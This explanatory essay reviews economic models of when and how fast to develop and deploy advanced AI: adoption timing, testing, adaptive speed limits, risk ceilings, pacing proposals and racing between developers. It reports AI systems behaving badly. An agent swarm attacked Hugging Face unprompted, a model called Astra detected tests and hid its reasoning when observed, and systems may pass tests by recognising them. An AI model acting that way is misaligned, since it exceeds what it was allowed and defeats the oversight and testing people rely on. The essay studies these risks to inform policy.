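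The case for gradual adoption is stronger than the case for those particular dates. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it started out 50% better, the formula would have the safest sectors switch at once and would shorten the time to full adoption in the slower-growth case to about 29 years. The surprising result that faster growth delays full adoption also depends on a 4% discount rate, which is barely above the 3.8% growth rate and so gives distant losses great weight. At a 5% discount rate the result reverses, with full adoption after about 32 years under faster growth and 36 years under slower growth.

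Acemoglu and Lensman also assume a disaster that society survives. They mention existential risk as a motivation, but the damage in their example is a multiple of one sector's output, and the other sectors keep operating. They acknowledge that early adoption might increase the danger or help people learn about it, but leave both possibilities for later work.

### Learning from use

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. Researchers in a laboratory might find that a new social media algorithm has harmless short-term effects but miss its effects on a whole society. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in Economic Policy in 2025), the economist Joshua Gans shows that when people learn about harms through widespread use, the advice to wait can be reversed.

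The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to come to light before the second. The probability of learning whether AI is harmful rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period according to this model, using invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the harm is 3 if it occurs, and results in the second period count for 90% as much as results in the first.

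| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | All | 46% |
| 40% | None | All | None |

At a 40% chance of harm, using AI for one period loses 0.2 on average. The trial is still worthwhile if the planner can withdraw AI afterwards, because there is a 60% chance of learning that it is safe and then benefiting from it. If the planner cannot withdraw it, the trial is not worthwhile. At a 35% chance of harm, a partial trial is best even when adoption is irreversible. Learning from use thus makes optimists more careful about an irreversible technology and can make mild pessimists more willing to experiment.

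Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", which needs no adoption. He expects it to work where a product behaves the same in the laboratory as outside it, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well where the effects depend on how people respond. For example, AI might at first make school assessment harder and demotivate pupils, but later give them new ways to learn. A short trial would show only the early effects.

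This is a good argument for releasing systems whose failures people can survive and correct. Gans focuses mainly on lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about AGI. His argument does not apply to a launch that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use the evidence.

Small trials are a compromise between keeping an algorithm in the laboratory and releasing it to the public. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. The regulator would then use the test results to decide whether to release it publicly or withdraw it. They argue that taxing harm alone cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers have different beliefs about the risks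 and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

### A speed limit when the developer knows more

Regulators usually know less about a system than the company building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this problem in a model where people learn both by waiting and by scaling the technology up. Scaling up can commit society to something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits.

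In each period, a single developer chooses how far to scale the technology, and it can never scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or limits, which may depend on what the developer has done so far.

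The solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information, then caps the developer at that level. The developer can go more slowly without penalty, and the cap changes as the regulator learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case. They consider every way the developer might privately learn about the technology, and every set of preferences that makes the developer more willing than society to take risks.

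The invented launch example shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose the developer feels only half of society's loss from an unsafe launch. It will then launch whenever it thinks the chance of safety is above 50%, although society would want at least 67%. The regulator estimates the chance at 70%, so the cap allows a launch, with an average score of 10 for society. If the developer has private evidence that is equally likely to put the chance at 60% or 80%, it launches in both cases and society still averages 10. If the evidence is instead equally likely to put the chance at 40% or 100%, the developer launches only in the second case and society averages 50. Any evidence bad enough to stop a reckless developer would also have stopped society, so the developer's private evidence can't lower society's average and may raise it.

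The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep the rule it sets. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, for instance by adding certain payments below the cap, but at some point the regulator would want to replace them with a better rule. A developer who expected this could change its behaviour to influence the new rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace in this way.

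Both theorems rely on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. There must be only one developer, so that nobody else can overtake it. That developer must dislike a harmful outcome at least somewhat and be no more cautious than society. A more cautious developer, such as a company that feared lawsuits, might stop a useful technology too early, and a cap could not make it continue.

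The worst case also leaves out the regulator's own beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is beneficial, and that the regulator knows how good or bad each outcome would be. In the launch example, a regulator who starts at 70% allows the launch and one who starts at 60% forbids it. The speed limit protects society against a developer with hidden knowledge, but it does not settle where the limit should be when people disagree about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and who should decide it, to democratic debate.

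*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), warns of "weak optimism", in which a developer stays just hopeful enough to continue although society would want to stop. This happens easily when harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster looks like good news. If a regulator relies on a simple tax on development, worst-case losses can be unlimited. A firm cap prevents this if the regulator raises it only when its own information improves.

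### Bostrom's testing model

A planner who expects test results does better to choose a policy that responds to them than to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom calculates such a policy for the period after AGI-capable systems exist but before anyone deploys them at scale. The planner starts this period uncertain about the launch risk, and considers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely.

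Safety research then lowers the risk in stages, as in his model of a pause without tests. The planner runs a test each time this research removes another 20% of the remaining risk. The system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner revises the odds of the seven starting levels and then decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

The average risk falls from 50% at the start to 40% by the first test. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. By the second test, the average risk would be 32% without any test results. Two passes lower it to about 13%, and two failures raise it to about 56%.

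The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them. Bostrom finds that the expected delay is usually short but above zero, often no more than a year or two unless the initial risk was high. He also finds that testing always improves the expected result over the best fixed pause for a planner with the same initial uncertainty and no tests. Sometimes it brings the launch forward, and sometimes it makes the launch safer. The percentage gains are small, and he says this is partly because the tests are infrequent and insensitive. They can identify terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

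Tests also become rarer as research slows, because each one depends on further progress. In the scenario where risk falls quickly for about a year and then much more slowly, the first five tests come after roughly two months, seven months, 1.7 years, six years and 17 years. A long pause would therefore bring little new information unless researchers found ways to test more often.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that each test gives independent evidence about the system's risk. Real tests may share the same blind spot. If a dangerous system passed one test because it recognised that it was being tested, it would probably pass the next for the same reason, and the second pass would add almost no new evidence. Bostrom also points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

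### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The stuck sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are an example.

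The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies a similar idea to AI policy and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance faster than evidence about their risks. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

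One partial way out of both dilemmas is to preserve option value by choosing early measures that produce evidence and are easy to reverse. Another is to keep alternatives available. Gans recommends funding several AI designs, even if one dominates the market, because a regulator who discovers a harmful design late needs something else to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then stayed with designs that were not the best for safety or efficiency.

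The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems shows how hard it is to judge early action afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the call seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The knowledge gained does count against the letter, but the absence of serious harm is weaker evidence. At the rate of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without serious harm lower the chance of an eventual disaster only from 20% to about 18%. If the danger begins only with systems more capable than today's, harmless years with weaker systems provide even less evidence about it.

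### Are today's tests good enough?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Suppose that in the invented example a third of unsafe systems recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones. The test then passes about 43% of unsafe systems instead of 20%, and the value of waiting falls from 45.9 to about 33, still far above the 10 from launching now. If every unsafe system did this, the result would carry no information and waiting would be worth only 9.

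Even a poor test can therefore justify waiting. In the example, waiting is better than launching now as long as the test catches more than about 14% of unsafe systems, assuming it still passes 90% of safe ones.

A test must be much better to justify a launch. If the system's initial chance of being safe is 50% instead of 70%, a planner should launch after a pass only if the test catches more than 55% of unsafe systems. If a third of unsafe systems recognise the test, it narrowly meets that standard, and waiting for it scores 1.5. If half recognise it, the planner should not launch even if the system passes.

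Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems current tests would catch, because nobody has a collection of systems known to be catastrophic to try them on. Researchers can get a rough estimate by hiding faults in systems and counting how many the testers find, though planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training. Until such estimates are reliable, the strongest reason to wait may be that safety research makes the systems themselves safer, and a pause is worth more if part of it is used to build better tests.

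## Can a rule for slowing AI limit both danger and delay?

In 2026, people who build AI began to propose rules for slowing its development, which many of them call "pacing". Such a rule has to reduce danger, but it also has to limit delay, because a country that slows down too much may lose its lead to a rival, and because people die while they wait for AI's benefits. Whether one rule can do both depends mostly on how much safety research achieves in the extra time.

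### The proposals

In the summer, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan report in their Noahpinion article, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were not calling for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support. Fist and Khan also favour preparing these tools, but they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

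A week later came the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out the group's four options:

| Option | Example | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier AI | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
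| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing |
| A lag on the models used for AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers are using |
| A cap on danger | 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

These are rules for a single country. The group has also proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

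*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have started to speed up the research that produces their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

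In his essay, Anthropic's CEO proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker measure, because the companies would still be building the systems and could use them internally.

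Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He would use the time for better engineering practice, research on controlling and understanding models, and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

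### What the companies did alone

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

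Anthropic's largest delay came later, when it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, as the Japanese site Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wants to protect its models better against theft and improve their behaviour. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if the safeguards are not ready in January.

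The announcement accompanied a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train or use new frontier models. The law would also require outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with capability. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait, which Amodei said could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

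Congress may not pass such a law soon. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats after November's elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes.

The pauses show that companies will accept some expensive delays that no law requires. But OpenAI's training halt lasted weeks, Anthropic's planned delay is about as long, and in each case the company decides when it has done enough. A company that waits much longer risks losing customers and researchers to rivals, and an agreement among companies to wait could break antitrust law.

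### State hazard and step hazard

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the danger in any month, and a development deadline, which caps how many months late each level of capability may arrive. The deadline is there because a rival might overtake a country that waits too long.

Gan models a period of AI development rather than a single launch. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Throughout, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

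The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. The names echo the state and step risks in McAleese's comparison, but here both dangers come from AI. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

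hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger of every later model. If the monthly hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The formula shows why slowing down can increase the danger. If a company takes twice as long to pass through each level of capability and learns nothing about safety, it faces twice the state hazard and the same step hazard. Slowing down lowers the total danger only if the company learns enough about safety in the extra time.

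### A 57-fold reduction in 30 months

Gan takes most of the scenario's inputs from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

The group also judged that outside assessors with the power to cap risk could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan uses this judgement to estimate the productivity of safety research, treating the cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, which Gan calls the fitted productivity.

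The ceiling is a hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies, or 0.0492 a month for all three. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can be greater than one, because it is a rate and not a probability.) The calculation then has four steps:

1. Dividing 2.82 by 0.0492 gives about 57, so danger must fall 57-fold. This takes safety knowledge of ln 57, or about 4.05.
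2. A company that moves all its computing power into safety research, instead of the usual 5%, learns only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. S then grows by 0.236 a month.
3. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives 17.2 months of all-out safety work.
4. The company has 30 months, and 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no schedule can limit both danger and delay as promised. The real threshold is higher, because 0.57 assumes that the company spends all 30 months on safety, which would leave no time to build the final model.

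The same steps work for other promises. Under the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month per company, danger must fall about 94-fold, and the minimum productivity rises to 0.64. If the country could accept only six months of delay under Gan's ceiling, the minimum productivity would be 0.72.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan also constructs a plan that a company could follow. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. It then develops capability on its original full-speed schedule, but a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, capability research needs only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest.

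This plan meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. It needs more than 0.57 mostly because step hazard doubles the danger at the last stage, and partly because some computing power goes to capability research. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a plan that works nor proves that none exists.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, because in the model services become far more valuable later. Many companies could not survive that long without revenue, so someone else would probably have to fund the plan. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would also leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, and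 customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

The 13% loss doesn't account for whether anyone survives to use the services. By a rough estimate that treats catastrophe as the end of all services, the plan delivers more than twice the expected value of full speed over five years.

Learning first is not always best. An extra month of pause reduces total danger when

safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger from operating the current model for the month

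In the scenario, a month of pause helps most at the start. After about month 16, a pause with the usual level of safety research does more harm than good because the current model is already so dangerous. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry to the capability and pause before deployment. The conflict is smaller if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that research productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time for a 12-month pause moves to month nine. Pausing then still leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

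### If safety research achieves nothing

The AI Futures Project's other options fix how companies use their computing power or models, so the dates are known in advance but the danger depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling instead fixes the danger and lets the delay grow. In Gan's simulation, the delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive as expected and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

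Gan calculates the risk if safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, minimum shares that delay the final model by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of danger. A lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

This concern applies to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which would also keep the newest models out of capability research. The wait should help if researchers learn a lot about each new model in that time, but if they learn little, it would mainly extend the period in which dangerous models are in use.

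A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the early model is fairly safe and the company's growing stock of computing power lets it move through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This result depends on assuming that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If sudden jumps are especially dangerous, the pause could increase the chance of catastrophe.

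### How much weight can the scenario bear?

The paper is a preprint by one economist. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft. Gan takes responsibility for the result. The central calculation is simple enough to check by hand, but its inputs are much less certain.

Gan's productivity figure, like the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's model, was not measured. It depends on the AI Futures Project's guess that its assessors could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and on treating that cut as the effect of a year's pause. If the same pause cut the risk only to 60%, research would remove about 3.6% of later danger a month, less than half of Gan's figure, and no rule could keep both danger and delay within the promised limits. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger implies that productivity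 is high. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

Amodei's bacteria comparison also counts against learning first. If researchers learn little about dangerous models by studying weaker ones, much of what they learn during an early pause will not help make the final model safe. Gan finds that if half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, learning first and then replaying development no longer guarantees limits on both danger and delay at the fitted productivity.

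The 75% risk at full speed is also one group's judgement. Gan shows that a lower figure leaves the minimum productivity unchanged, but only if the ceiling is lowered in proportion. If the risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. People less worried about AI should therefore find it easier to keep both promises, provided they don't also demand a stricter ceiling.

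The deadline has better support. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so American companies may be able to delay for 12 months without losing their lead. But the lead would depend on what both sides do, whereas Gan treats it as fixed.

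Enforcing a ceiling requires someone to measure a risk that nobody can observe directly. A company with a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a company with a 3% risk has a 69% chance, so a year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish them. Assessors have to rely on tests and models' written reasoning, and both are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The other options are easier to check, although an inspector may find it hard to tell safety research from capability research.

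A low monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months would together have a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under Gan's slightly looser ceiling, the chance would be 77%. The plan in the scenario stays far below these totals because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk could instead set a budget for the whole period, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, but this would have the same problems of measurement and time.

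### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

In Gan's model, safety research can be useless but never harmful. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that it could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not keep her on the rock. Giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Their argument about AI has the same form:

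1. AI will at some point fail disastrously.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle because it appears sound but has an implausible conclusion, and they find it hard to refute.

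The third premise is realistic. Under Gan's ceiling, the fastest permitted speed is

speed = (ceiling × e^S − state hazard) / step hazard per unit of progress

More safety knowledge increases S, so the company may advance faster while the monthly danger stays the same.

Optimists reject the first premise, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. If AI carries a 1% risk every year forever, failure is certain, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and each gain in reliability is harder than the last. Causing damage, however, takes no precision. If AI strengthens both attack and defence, even a brief advantage for attack could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show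 that a catastrophic one is certain.

However, the argument can hold without certainty. Suppose that without safety work, AI would fail early and kill 10,000 people, and everyone would then stop building it. If safety work prevented that failure but left a 1% chance of human extinction, it would raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 80 million.

This example depends on everyone stopping after the early failure, but an AI disaster might not end AI development the way a fall ends the climber's climb. Cappelen and colleagues call such replies holism because they consider everything that follows the first failure. The events of 2026 support holism, since the Hugging Face attack did little damage and alarmed the whole industry, yet OpenAI's halt lasted only weeks. If developers carry on after an early failure, neglecting safety leaves them just as exposed to the next one.

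Another reply is mitigation, or limiting the damage when AI fails. Backups and isolated computer networks could limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would help much less against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

Cappelen and colleagues also concede that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, the objection applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause a failure that bad. If nothing could be worse than killing everyone, safety work can no longer raise the stakes once a system could do that. The objection is therefore strongest for systems whose failures people would survive. A regulator who takes it seriously could lower the ceiling as safety knowledge grows, so that better safety makes AI less dangerous instead of only making it faster. Lowering the ceiling would use up more of the time the deadline allows.

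## What changes when no one controls the pace?

Several companies and at least two governments influence the pace of AI development, and each has to guess what the others will do if it slows down, so the overall pace can end up faster than any of them wants. The timing models instead assume that one planner chooses the launch date, and Gan's risk ceiling assumes a regulator that every company obeys.

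### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

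Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning is worth about s − Δ to that team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore choose to win this way whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader must keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

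The table gives the average chance of disaster in this model when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

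Adding teams raises the danger because it makes a narrow lead more likely. Knowledge of rivals' progress also raises it, because a leader who discovers a close rival cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. The danger is lower when teams differ greatly in skill, since cutting corners then rarely changes who wins.

People in a laboratory version of such a race behaved much as the theory suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Because the game was abstract, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real company.

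### Two developers who would both rather slow down

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

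Two developers can want the same thing and still not do it. In an invented example, they compete for a prize worth 100. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50 on average. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 10% if both slow down and 50% if either races. Each cell gives A's expected score and then B's.

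| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 10, 40 |
| A races | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

If A expects B to slow down, A should slow down too, because it gets 45 instead of 40. If A expects B to race, A should race, because it gets 25 instead of 10. The same is true for B, so each prefers to slow down only if the other does. But A gains only 5 by slowing down if B does too, and loses 15 if B races, so A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will slow down before doing so itself.

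The result depends on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of disaster from racing is 30% instead of 50%, a developer scores 56 by racing alone and 45 if both hold back, so each races whatever the other does, and both end up with 35. Mutual restraint becomes stable only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 44%. If one developer estimates 30% and the other 50%, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Disagreement about the odds can therefore prevent a pause even when both developers would gain from it by their own estimates.

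Sharing the prize reduces how confident developers need to be in each other. If the racer gets 60 and the slower developer gets 40, each needs to be only 25% sure that the other will go slowly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study developers promising in advance to share extreme profits. The promise would have to remain binding on a company that had just become extraordinarily powerful.

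### What happens when rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, whereas the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* watch each other as they advance. Each step raises the hazard rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped permanently.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% because the market grows and another 50% because the firm takes business from its rival. Two evenly matched firms continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8 per period, by which time the total chance of disaster is about 78%. If they could commit to stopping together, they would ignore the business they take from each other, since those gains cancel out, and would stop at a hazard rate of 0.3, with a total chance of disaster of about 22%.

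This result assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If each takes long enough to notice, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stops loses business until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fast monitoring prevents endless racing if the firms trust each other enough, but neither stops if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can even do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

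*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms can pause and resume, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that they do not control. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. For two firms with equal capability, pacing together pays better than racing together only if the hazard rate exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if racing adds five percentage points a year to profit growth, the hazard rate must be above 5% a year.

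A more dangerous technology makes restraint easier. At low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk always racing is no longer a stable strategy. Faster safety progress and more patient owners also favour restraint. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival can react.

Both papers assume that the firms know and agree on how dangerous each step is. If they disagreed, the optimistic firm would act as though the risk were low. Both papers also assume that the firms count only their own lost profits. Executives who cared about everyone else's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

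Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues on the value of information. Armstrong and colleagues model teams that choose only once, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can respond to each other, so a firm can use that knowledge to reward restraint. Evidence that a rival has stopped is therefore more helpful than evidence that it is close behind.

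*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, since dropping out would not protect them from another firm's AGI.

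Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help under some conditions. Mergers would also concentrate power, and someone worried about a few people controlling superintelligence might consider that the greater danger.

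Competition can delay deployment as well as speed it up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. Holding back is less plausible when a launch might give the winner a permanent lead.

### How a pause can backfire

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of second best. When one condition for the ideal outcome cannot be met, moving closer to the ideal in some other respect may make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly normally helps consumers, but if the monopoly pollutes heavily and keeps its output low, breaking it up may increase pollution.

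Pausing AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a careful company could launch today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a year's pause would cut that to 5%. A careless rival six months behind would launch with a 40% risk. If both companies pause, the risk falls from 10% to 5%, but if only the careful one does, the rival launches first and the risk rises to 40%. The pause therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance that it binds both companies is above about 86%.

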